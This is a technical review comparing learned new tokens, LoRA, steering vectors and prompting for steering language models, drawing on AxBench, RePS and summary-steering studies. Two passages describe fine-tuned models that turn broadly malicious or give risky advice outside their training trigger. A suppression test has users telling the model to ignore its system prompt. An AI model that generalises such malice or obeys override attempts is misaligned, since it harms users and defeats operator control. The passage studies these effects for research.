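Park and colleagues conclude that new words steer better than rank-8 LoRA "under matched training setups". They add that they did not look for settings that suit LoRA, and that the repetition limits the comparison.

Park and colleagues trained both the words and the LoRA adapters at a learning rate of 0.0001, but a shared setting can favour either method. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026), a study of trained words discussed below, used that rate for LoRA but one fifty times higher for new tokens, and Hewitt and colleagues used an even higher one in their position paper. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the shared rate was normal for LoRA and, if anything, less suitable for the words. If so, LoRA's failure to stop needs another explanation, which Park and colleagues do not offer.

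The ~kidmode word was also trained for ten passes through the data, while the LoRA it was compared with had five. The word scored 0.4 points higher on a ten-point scale, a difference small enough that the extra training could account for it.

An adapter has 3,407,872 trained numbers, 832 times as many as the 4,096 for a new word, but the difference in time is much smaller.

| Training run | Minutes per pass | Passes | Total minutes |
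|---|---|---|---|
| ~short, word | 50.3 | 5 | 252 |
| ~short, LoRA | 80.3 | 5 | 402 |
| ~kidmode, word | 54.0 | 10 | 540 |
| ~kidmode, LoRA | 88.9 | 5 | 445 |

A pass took 37–39% less time for a word than for LoRA, but the ~kidmode word took longer to train in total. Training a word requires computing the gradient, the direction in which to adjust each number, back through every layer of the frozen model to the input. Berthon and colleagues warn that it can therefore take a comparable amount of compute to fine-tuning. A word needs far less storage than the adapter, about 8 kilobytes compared with about 7 megabytes at two bytes per number, though both are tiny beside the model.

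### Fine-tuning with an off switch

Park and colleagues also argue that a fine-tuned model is less flexible, because it can respond only in the manner it learned, whereas a user can leave the new word out of the prompt. This inflexibility is partly due to how they trained the LoRA adapter. They removed the sentence that could have served as a trigger, so the adapter had no chance to learn when to stay inactive. An operator can still unload the adapter, as Hu and colleagues intended.

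Engineers can also build the switch into the adapter. In *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025), the model computes queries, keys and values with its original weights W until a short invocation sequence appears, and with W + Δ from that sequence onwards, where Δ is the adapter's low-rank change. The model therefore processes everything before the sequence exactly as the base model would, and a conversation without the sequence never uses the adapter. This gives fine-tuning the same guarantee that learned words have. Greenewald and colleagues designed the method to save time, since the software can reuse keys and values it has already stored. They found no loss of accuracy compared with ordinary LoRA, although the adapter sometimes needed a higher rank.

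A simpler option is to train the weights on examples that contain a particular phrase, in the hope that the behaviour stays tied to it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests this on models trained to write insecure code, which tend to become malicious in unrelated conversations too. During training, the system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without a system prompt, the models rarely showed the broader malice. It returned when the system prompt was "You are evil", and to some degree with "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code".

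Combining a new token with weight training does not remove this leakage. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a token for a special "quarantine" context to a 120-billion-weight NVIDIA model. They trained the model's weights on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave only in that context, then on harmful financial, medical and sports advice with the token in the system prompt. With the token removed, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same system prompts but without the documents or the new token. Even without the token, the rate rose again when prompts resembled the training prompts, and the approach did not work robustly at two other model sizes. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which uses no new token, did better on risky advice.

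When a model's weights are fine-tuned on prompts that contain a phrase, leaving out the phrase turns the trained behaviour off less reliably than leaving out a learned word or not invoking an activated LoRA. The changed weights are still in use without the phrase, so the model must have learned to limit the behaviour to prompts that contain it.

### "Not" and "anti-"

Park and colleagues also tried modifiers on one of their words, ~kidmode. They asked Mistral to explain natural language processing and varied the final sentence of the prompt. With "a ~kidmode answer", the model described it as a way for computers to understand words as a person does. With "a not ~kidmode answer", the model described it as a subfield of artificial intelligence that uses computational techniques. With "an anti-~kidmode answer", the model discussed named entity recognition, part-of-speech tagging and other components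 at length.

They take this as a sign that the word marks a position on a scale from childish to technical, and that modifiers can shift this position. The training data make that plausible, because the rejected responses were highly technical. The embedding was therefore trained on the contrast between the two ends of the scale, whereas Gemma's words were trained on the contrast between a concept and an ordinary answer.

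The evidence is three outputs for one question, with no ratings over the 300 test questions. Unmodified Mistral already scores only 3.0 for child-friendliness, so "not ~kidmode" may have just cancelled the word and produced the default answer. The "anti-" answer is more interesting because cancelling the word would not by itself make an answer more technical than usual. Rating all three requests and the plain question on the same test set would show whether there is a graded effect.

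### Words for procedures

Mistral could already write briefly or in a child-friendly style on request. Berthon and colleagues ask whether a new word can also make the model perform a procedure it otherwise fails at, such as an operation on a list of digits.

Berthon and colleagues first tested ordinary words. They gave four open models three examples and had them complete patterns of zeros and ones using either XOR, which gives 1 where two inputs differ, or XNOR, which gives 1 where they match. Adding the name "XOR" to the prompt raised accuracy more than adding a written definition did, but neither the name nor the definition helped with XNOR. Because "XOR" is about 15 times as common in books as "XNOR", the researchers suggest that a name comes to stand for a procedure when the model has been trained on enough uses of it.

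They produce that exposure deliberately with a "skill-centred" dataset, in which every example requires the new skill and many also require skills the model already has. They add 20 new tokens for each skill rather than one, and train by maximizing the likelihood of correct answers, without rejected responses.

In the main experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, to perform seven operations, such as sorting digits or adding 1 to each, alone and in sequence. They then froze its weights and taught it two more operations. SHIFT moves the last digit to the front, turning 472 into 247. INV-POL replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1, the reverse of an operation the model had already learned. For each run, they left one previously learned operation out of the 100,000 training examples and later tested the new operation in combination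 with it.

Three methods were trained on the same examples. The first learned new words that replaced the operation's name in the prompt, and the second learned a soft prompt of 20 tokens placed before the whole input. Each of these trained 17,920 parameters, while the third, a rank-16 LoRA, trained about 2.9 million. All three were nearly perfect when the new skill was combined with operations from its training set. When it was combined with the operation left out of that set, the new words did best, followed by the soft prompt and then LoRA. Since the soft prompt had as many parameters as the new words, part of the words' advantage must come from placing the tokens where the operation's name would go.

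Among the new words, INV-POL averaged 85% in pairs with an omitted operation and SHIFT averaged 72%, but SHIFT scored only 52% with ascending sort and 46% with descending sort. The test used both orders of the two operations equally often, and shifting digits before sorting them does not change the result. A model that ignored SHIFT and only sorted would therefore get about half of these right, so there is no sign that SHIFT combined with sorting.

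Two further tests help explain why the words combined as well as they did:

- **Training data.** When INV-POL appeared only alone during training, its average with omitted operations was 36%. It rose to 60% with pairs in the training data and 85% with sequences of up to three, for the same total number of examples.
- **Number of tokens.** Five tokens were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on familiar combinations. Accuracy on new ones improved up to about 20 tokens and then fell.

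Berthon and colleagues infer that training a small number of values discourages the model from memorizing particular combinations. This could also explain LoRA's poor results, but they tested only one LoRA rank, and a smaller adapter might have generalized better.

Next they put the separately trained words for SHIFT and INV-POL into the same prompt. Accuracy was well above what the frozen model achieved with 10 to 100 examples of each skill in its prompt. They excluded LoRA from this comparison, arguing that separately trained adapters need retraining before they can work together, although engineers do merge adapters.

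In the last experiment, which used ordinary language, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, had to write a short text containing both a modus ponens ("if P then Q; P; hence Q") and a statistical syllogism, which argues from what is usually true to a single case. The untouched model did badly, even though the prompt defined both and gave an example of each. Two new words were then trained on 300 examples per skill, written by OpenAI's GPT-5, and together they achieved high accuracy on 50 requests for both. The trained words therefore did better than definitions in the prompt, which was not the case in the Mistral experiment. The result is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because each LoRA in the comparison had learned only one of the two skills.

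Berthon and colleagues acknowledge that trained tokens work only for tasks reasonably close to what the model saw in earlier training, since the frozen weights must still perform the task. INV-POL is a favourable case because it is the reverse of a known operation.

### Forgetting

Changing a model's weights in training can damage abilities that depended on the old values, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Freezing the weights avoids this, and the conference summary of *Skill Neologisms* describes adding skills "without the risk of forgetting". The paper does not measure forgetting for any of the three methods. It assumes that new words avoid forgetting because the weights stay fixed, which is true for prompts that do not contain those words.

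*Reasoning with Neologisms*, Berthon and van der Schaar's follow-up on string manipulation, compares new words with fine-tuning. Straightforward fine-tuning badly damaged skills the model had learned earlier, but it was still better than new words at combining new skills with old ones, by a margin that shrank in larger models. In the digit experiments, LoRA was the worst at combining skills, which suggests that the ranking depends on the task and the kind of fine-tuning.

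How much LoRA forgets is itself in dispute. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that it preserved other abilities better than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, but learned the new material less well. Later results point in several directions:

- *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting of 19.9% for full fine-tuning and 0.6% for LoRA when BERT, an older Google model, learned several tasks in turn. Full fine-tuning still ended with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%.
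- *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found comparable forgetting with both methods.
- *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found the reverse of the BERT result. LoRA lost 6.0 points on tests outside the training material, while full fine-tuning lost 1.9 or 4.7, depending on the training set.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) traces part of the disagreement to the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues compared the methods at the rate where each learned best. Lowering the rate makes full fine-tuning both learn less and forget less, and across a range of rates there was always a fully fine-tuned model that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. The damage that a learned word avoids therefore depends partly on the learning rate chosen for fine-tuning. A fair comparison would try several learning rates and also test the model's other abilities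 with the new word in the prompt.

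## Steering vectors against prompting and fine-tuning on hundreds of concepts

None of the experiments with learned words described so far includes a steering vector. The main broad test of steering vectors against prompting and fine-tuning is *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark from which Hewitt and colleagues took their five odder concepts. It compares twelve methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. Learned words are not among the methods, but every method is tested on the same concepts, and all the new training data comes from one set of examples.

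### The concepts and the examples

Each concept is a short description, such as references to rental services and associated equipment, or layout attributes in interface design. Language models wrote most of the descriptions, which come from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features inside language models. Wu and colleagues sampled a separate list of 500 concepts for each of four layers: 10 and 20 in the smaller model, and 20 and 31 in the larger.

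Each concept has 144 training examples, which cost less than one cent to generate. In half of them, GPT-4o-mini answers an instruction and includes the concept, even if it fits badly. The other half are ordinary answers by the Gemma model to different instructions.

The prompting baseline is stronger than a bare request. GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt for the concept, sometimes with examples, and the prompt goes before the user's instruction. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives an example in which a prompt asking for references to programming constructs and data structures precedes the question "How can I make a cake?" The fine-tuning baselines train only on the answers that contain the concept.

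### How the benchmark scores an answer

GPT-4o-mini also acts as the judge and gives the three marks, from 0 to 2, that the learned-word test later reused: concept (c), instruction (i) and fluency (f). The instruction mark is lenient, because the judge considers only whether the answer is on the right topic. An uninformative answer can get full marks. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any mark is 0

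An answer rated 1 for concept, instruction and fluency scores 1. An answer rated 2 for instruction and fluency but 0 for the concept scores 0, even though its arithmetic mean is higher (1.33). The formula therefore gives no credit to a method that leaves the model's usual answer unchanged, or to one that produces text full of the concept that does not address the question.

Each answer scores either 0 or between 1 and 2, so a method that averages 0.24 scored above 0 on 12% to 24% of its answers.

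Wu and colleagues chose a steering strength separately for each method and concept. They took ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and generated an answer of up to 128 tokens to each at 14 strengths. They used five instructions to pick the best strength and the other five to compute the reported score. For example, if strength 0.8 does best on the first five with an average of 0.9, but averages 0.5 on the other five, the benchmark records 0.5, even if strength 1.0 would have scored 0.7 there. Scoring on separate instructions prevents a lucky choice among 14 strengths, based on only five answers, from inflating the result. Prompting and fine-tuning had no strength to tune, so the vectors had an advantage in this respect.

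### Four kinds of steering vector

AxBench includes a difference-in-means method called DiffMean. It averages activations over all the tokens in the examples with the concept, subtracts the same average for the examples without it, and scales the result to length 1. The examples are not matched pairs as in CAA, so fewer of the irrelevant differences cancel out. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers with the concept, and Gemma wrote those without it. For a programming concept, the examples with the concept are also about code, while most of the others are not. The vector may therefore contain some of the difference between the two models' writing, or between code and prose, as well as the concept.

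A supervised steering vector w comes from training. The model reads an example answer y to a prompt x while w is added to the residual stream at every position, and gradient descent changes w to make the answer more probable:

L(w) = −Σ log p( y_t | x, earlier tokens of y; h ← h + w )

The sum runs over the tokens y_t of the answer. This is the likelihood loss from the learned-word experiments, applied to a vector in a middle layer. Wu and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, although they write that training maximizes the probability.

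They also introduce ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning, which trains one vector both to detect a concept and to produce it. Training works as follows:

1. Each token gets a detection score, a_i = max(0, h_i · w), which is high when its activation points in the direction of w.
2. The average of the k highest scores becomes the strength m.
3. The model runs with m·w added at every position, and training raises the probability of the example answer.
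4. A penalty proportional to the remaining scores discourages w from responding to most tokens.

For example, if k = 2 and the scores are 6, 4, 1 and 0, then m is 5 and the penalty applies only to the 1. After training, an operator adds αw, as with a difference in means.

The fourth kind of vector comes from a sparse autoencoder and requires no examples of the concept. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each entry, called a feature, has an encoder vector, used to measure how active the feature is, and a decoder vector, which it contributes to the reconstruction. Steering adds the decoder vector to the residual stream. Wu and colleagues used GemmaScope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma, and steered each concept with the feature whose description had supplied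 it. This should favour the autoencoders, because every concept on the list is supposed to match one of their features.

### Prompting ahead, averaging far behind

The table gives the average overall scores for these four vectors and the main alternatives. LoReFT is a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices to edit the residual stream at positions in the prompt.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
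|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | not tested | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
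| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

In the 2B model, prompting and the better fine-tuning methods performed about equally well. In the 9B model, prompting improved by nearly half, more than any other method, which suggests that written requests work better than changes to activations in a more capable model. The full fine-tuning figures are the least certain because they cover only 20 concepts per list.

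Prompting does not depend on a layer, so the small difference between its two scores for each model comes from the different concept lists. Difference-in-means steering scored 40% lower at the later layer than at the earlier one in the 2B model, and 51% lower in the 9B model. The choice of layer therefore strongly affects this method, and AxBench tested only two layers per model.

For concepts about mathematics, the training instructions were school maths problems, but the test instructions were general requests. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, suggests that this mismatch lowered the scores of the trained methods but not of prompting, which needs no training.

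At most 2.6% of the supervised steering vector's answers avoided a score of zero, even though it was trained directly to produce answers with the concept, and ReFT-r1 did far better with a similar objective. The training settings are the likely cause. Wu and colleagues chose the learning rate and other settings for all the vector methods by how well the methods detected concepts, because a full search on steering was too expensive, and the settings that work best for detection may not work well for steering.

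### Detection

The detection test measures how well each method distinguishes texts that contain a concept from texts that do not. For a steering vector, a text's score depends on how far its activations point in the vector's direction. The metric is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

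| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference in means scored highest, although its lead over ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant. The test included some hard cases, in which a text used a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense. Even so, a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, so most of these concepts can be detected from vocabulary alone. "Prompting" here meant asking GPT-4o-mini whether the concept was present. The same model grades the steered answers, and its score of 0.929 indicates that those concept grades contain some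 error.

Wu and colleagues also used the training examples to pick the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. A vector that detects a concept well may therefore do little to produce it, which matters for any claim about where a model represents the concept.

### Training a vector to steer

Wu, Yu and colleagues returned to the supervised steering vector in May 2025 and tuned it for steering. They tried 72 combinations of settings for each method and loss on the Gemma 2 models, and settled on learning rates four to eight times higher than AxBench's. They also multiplied the vector by a random factor from 2 to 20 at each training step. Activations in the middle of a model have a large magnitude, so a small steering vector hardly changes them until training enlarges it. The multiplication makes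 the vector large enough from the start. Without it, results varied much more across combinations of settings.

With these changes, the plain likelihood loss averaged 0.650 on the four AxBench lists, compared with 0.026 in the original study. The near-zero score was therefore a failure of the training procedure and is little evidence of what a trained vector can do. On the same concepts and at the same layers, the trained vector now scored more than twice as high as the difference-in-means vector, although the latter was not retuned.

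They then proposed a new loss, Reference-free Preference Steering, or RePS. It needs pairs of answers to the same instruction. In one pair, the ordinary answer explains that a fixed asset in finance is something a company owns and uses over the long term. The steered answer, for the concept of biochemical compounds, compares a fixed asset to a protein structure. Write y_c for the steered answer, y_r for the ordinary one and |y| for the number of tokens in an answer. The loss combines two comparisons:

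Δ⁺ = (β⁺ / |y_c|) log p_steer(y_c | x) − (1 / |y_r|) log p_steer(y_r | x)

Δ⁻ = (β⁻ / |y_r|) log p_null(y_r | x) − (1 / |y_c|) log p_null(y_c | x)

L = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

For p_steer, the model runs with the vector w added, and training makes the steered answer more likely than the ordinary one. For p_null, the model runs with any positive component of its activations along w removed, and the preference is reversed. Training therefore produces a vector that adds the concept when it is added to the activations and suppresses the concept when its direction is removed from them. The weight β⁺ is the unsteered model's log-probability for the ordinary answer minus its log-probability for the steered one, with a minimum of 1, so less natural steered answers count more. β⁻ is the opposite difference with the same minimum, so it usually stays at 1.

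Unlike APO-up and DPO, RePS does not use the untrained model as a reference, because that model would almost never bring proteins into an answer about finance. BiPO, an earlier steering-vector loss that does use this reference, scored only 0.17 to 0.22 on the Gemma 2 lists.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
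| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, likelihood loss | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, likelihood loss | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

A RePS vector beat prompting at layer 10 of the 2B model, and LoRA trained with RePS beat prompting on both concept lists for the 2B model. Prompting scored higher in the larger models. The vector reached 83% of prompting's score in Gemma-3-12B and 82% in Gemma-3-27B, compared with an average of 27% for difference in means in the original study.

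The new loss, RePS, accounts for little of that progress in the Gemma 3 models. It raised the vector's score by 0.011 in the 12B model and 0.041 in the 27B model, but repeated runs of the same configuration could differ by up to 0.05. The gain was clearer at layer 20 of the 9B model, where RePS closed about a third of the gap between the likelihood loss and prompting. Most of the improvement since AxBench seems to come from better tuning and random steering strengths, which helped both losses.

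A single vector also beat LoRA in both Gemma 3 models. This would be surprising if it held up, but Wu, Yu and colleagues caution that tuning LoRA's settings more thoroughly might raise its scores.

The Gemma 3 columns come from a different setup than the Gemma 2 columns. They cover 100 concepts instead of 500 per list, use training instructions without the mismatch described above, and allow answers of 768 tokens instead of 128. The team chose 768 because prompting scored best at that length. The rise in prompting's score from about 1.07 to about 1.5 may therefore be due as much to longer answers as to better models. In a July 2025 blog post for the Stanford NLP Group, Wu described the steering methods published since AxBench as promising but not breakthroughs.

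### Suppression and attempts to override it

Adding the same vectors with a negative strength can suppress a concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this on instructions rewritten to elicit the concept, a kind of test that is missing for the negated words in Gemma. In scoring, they replaced the concept mark c with 2 − c and kept the rest of the formula. The prompt used for comparison told the model to avoid the concept.

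They also tried 20 rules that a program can check, such as using emojis or writing only in capital letters. For each rule, the method had to stop the model from following it, first in ordinary conditions and then when the user told the model to ignore the system prompt.

| Test | Prompt, 12B | RePS vector, 12B | Prompt, 27B | RePS vector, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench concepts | 1.297 | 1.035 | 1.258 | 1.031 |
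| Rules, ordinary conditions | 0.769 | 1.104 | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| Rules, user tries to override | 0.427 | 0.870 | 0.275 | 0.734 |

Prompting suppressed the AxBench concepts better, but the vector did better on rules and held up better when the user tried to override the prompt. In the 27B model, this attack lowered the prompt's score by 0.499 and the vector's by 0.226. The vector was already ahead on rules before the attack, so robustness doesn't account for all of its lead under attack. Placing the prompt after the user's message made the defence even weaker, at 0.171 and 0.135. Against a different attack, which fills the conversation with many examples of broken rules, a prompt placed after the message did about as well as the vector.

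This result is the clearest practical argument for steering vectors in the AxBench line of work, because a user can argue against an instruction in the prompt but cannot directly remove a vector that the operator adds. However, the scores include no baseline for a model without suppression, so they rank the methods but don't show how much of the concept each one removed.

### Choosing autoencoder features differently

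Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that bad labels contributed to the autoencoder features' poor results. Language models write Neuronpedia's labels from examples of text where a feature is active, and Wu and colleagues themselves noted that such labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas.

Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it was active, then looked for a tag that matched the posts with high shares. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, used an existing test to remove features predicted to steer badly, and took the 50 best matches from each forum. They then steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32.

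On several forums, these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA, which had averaged about 0.6 on the 9B model. Randomly chosen features with their Neuronpedia labels scored low, much as in AxBench. The result also held at layer 17, which the researchers had not used when developing the method. Removing the test that predicts steering ability made only a modest difference, so choosing features by what they respond to can work for steering. In AxBench, choosing features by detection did not help, but the two studies used different selection procedures and different concepts.

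Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and did not train LoRA on the new concepts, which weakens the comparison. The new concepts are single-word topics, which are easier than AxBench's long descriptions. Prompting also scored higher on them, so LoRA probably would have too. Their procedure also drops any tag for which it finds no good feature. That is reasonable for studying what an autoencoder has learned, but a user who needs a particular concept cannot swap it for another.

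The AxBench paper describes choosing a steering strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen seem to have misread this, since they state that AxBench applied one strength to all features and present their own per-feature choice as another difference. They did use more data to choose the strength, with 20 instructions per feature where AxBench used ten.

Prompting still performed better overall, and an attempt to repeat the result in Llama-3.1-8B did not steer that model well. When Gemma was steered with an "alcohol" feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. That answer received a good AxBench score, 1.5 out of 2. When a "Spain" feature made the model write a code comment in Spanish, the judge gave it 0 for the concept.

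### Learned words and the AxBench scale

Prompting also leads in tests on other models. *MAxBench* (2026), a newer benchmark that includes AxBench scores, reports 1.77 for prompting in Gemma-3-27B, compared with 0.56 for a difference in means and 0.37 for ReFT-r1. In Llama-3.1-8B the figures are 1.70, 0.56 and 0.35. Prompting's lead was in doubt only in Gemma-3-1B, where it averaged 0.61 with a wide spread. *MAxBench* also lists a method called "Embedding", with scores from 0.20 to 0.72. That name could describe several techniques besides training a new word, so these scores may not be for learned words.

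The only AxBench scores that clearly belong to learned words are therefore those of Hewitt and colleagues, who averaged 1.79 over five concepts. Next to the 0.239 of a difference in means, or even the 1.269 of a RePS vector, that looks like a decisive win. But almost everything about the two tests differs:

| | Original AxBench | Learned words |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | Gemma-3-4B |
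| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
| Concepts | 500 per list, from text, code and maths | 5, from text only |
| Training answers with the concept | 72 per concept | 2,010 per concept |
| Author of those answers | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma itself |
| Test instructions | From a different collection than the training ones | From the same genre pool as the training ones |
| Average score for a written prompt | 0.894 | 1.82 |

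The last row shows how much the set-up affects scores. A written description of the concept, with no training, scored twice as high in the learned-word test as in the original AxBench. So a method could score near 2 in one test and below 1 in the other, even if it controlled the concept equally well in both.

Dividing each score by the prompting score from the same test removes part of the problem. The learned words reached 98% of the prompt's score, and the RePS vector reached 82–83% in the Gemma 3 models. This comparison still favours the words, because they were trained on Gemma's answers to the same prompt they had to match, with 28 times as many examples of the concept as the vector had. A RePS vector trained on the same 2,010 answers might close much of the gap.

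## How steering strength affects text quality and reliability

AxBench reports results for each steering vector only at a strength chosen to suit it. Increasing the strength usually brings out more of the concept but makes the text worse. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) measured this trade-off in *Beyond Multiple Choice* using summaries, which readers can check against a source.

### Steering summaries

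The researchers had 13 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarize chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of the summaries. Each steering vector was the difference between a model's mean activations on two contrasting sets of text. For sentiment, toxicity and readability, each vector came from 100 pairs of texts, written by Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, that differed mainly in that property. For each of 50 topics, the researchers contrasted its description with those of the other 49. They added the vectors to the models' activations at middle-to-late layers, using eleven strengths from −5 to 5.

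Steering shifted the summaries' topic, sentiment and readability in the intended direction. Toxicity hardly changed until the strength reached about 2, and then the text often just repeated toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute the resistance at lower strengths to the models' safety training. Subtracting the toxicity vector had no measurable effect because the summaries already contained almost no toxicity, a problem that also affects the negated words in Gemma.

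GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, rated 250 summaries from 0 to 1 at each strength of readability steering to check the automatic measures of quality. Positive strengths steer towards simpler language.

| Strength | Faithful to the source | Fluent | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| −0.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
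| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

In these ratings, serious damage to the text starts below strength 2, whereas Braun and colleagues place it beyond 2. Fluency drops from 0.93 at strength 1 to 0.69 at 1.5 and 0.45 at 2. Almost all the useful control over simplicity lies between −1 and 1. Simplicity peaks at strength 0.5, and going from −1 to −2 makes the text only slightly more complex while fluency falls by more than half.

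As steering strength increases, the model first invents facts that suit the vector and then starts repeating itself. In one news example, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote without steering that the airline Finnair had faced criticism on social media over its flights in Ukrainian airspace. With positive sentiment at strength 1.5, it wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". Steering sentiment produced invented facts more often than steering readability, probably because simplifying a sentence doesn't require changing its content. Invented facts are harder to notice than repetition because the text still reads well. Strong steering harmed the text of larger models less.

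### Steering, prompting and both

The comparison prompts added a short phrase to the request, such as "using simple and easy to understand language". The table gives average results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles. "Prompt against" means a request for negative sentiment, complex language, no toxicity or less of the topic.

| Property | Strength −2 | Strength −1 | Prompt against | Neutral prompt | Prompt for | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
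|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic score | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| School grade needed to read it | 14.3 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Braun and colleagues conclude that steering controls small models better than prompting does. At strength 1, though, the two methods are close, and prompting increased positive sentiment and complex language more. Steering is clearly better for sentiment and topic at strength 2, but text quality may suffer at that strength. The risk depends on the property being steered. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, summaries steered for sentiment stayed about as similar to the reference summaries up to strength 1.5, while steering for toxicity sharply reduced the similarity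 above strength 1. Prompting had almost no effect on quality at any model size, and in larger models it controlled the properties about as well as steering.

Difference-in-means vectors did much better here than in AxBench, where prompting scored almost four times as high as they did. The two studies differ in ways that favour steering in this one. Sentiment and readability are broad properties that can affect every sentence, whereas AxBench tests concepts such as mentions of rental equipment. AxBench also used a tailored prompt for each concept and took text quality into account, while the scores in the table above measure only the property.

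Combining a prompt with a steering vector worked best, provided the steering strength stayed low. In Gemma-3-12B, adding the prompt at a strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 without the prompt, so the combination gives strong control at strengths where the text is still sound. Above a strength of about 1, the combination damaged topic-focused summaries more than steering alone did. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama, it also produced toxic summaries at moderate strengths, which neither method did alone.

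### Outside the familiar range

During training, each layer of a model adapts to the activations that earlier layers produce. A large steering vector can give later layers activations unlike any they processed in training, so those layers may not respond sensibly.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by the summarization study's first author, uses a scale that makes the size of the push easier to see. Let s be the steering vector, which runs from the average activation without the concept to the average with it, and let μ be the midpoint between the two averages. The position of an activation a along this line is

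κ = 2 (a − μ) · s / ‖s‖²

The average example has κ = −1 without the concept and κ = 1 with it. Adding the steering vector s at strength α raises κ by 2α. A strength of 1 therefore moves the average example without the concept to the average with it, a strength of 2 moves it to κ = 3, and a strength of 5 moves it to κ = 9. If activations with the concept have a standard deviation of 0.5 on this scale, a strength of 2 puts the example four standard deviations above their average.

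Even a strength of 1 can overshoot. Suppose the model has written two cheerful sentences under steering. Its next activation may already be near 1 because the text so far is cheerful, and the vector then pushes it to 3. Attention adds to the effect, since each new position also draws on earlier positions that the vector has shifted. The effect of a vector added at every position can therefore accumulate, so its strength at a single position is not a measure of its total effect.

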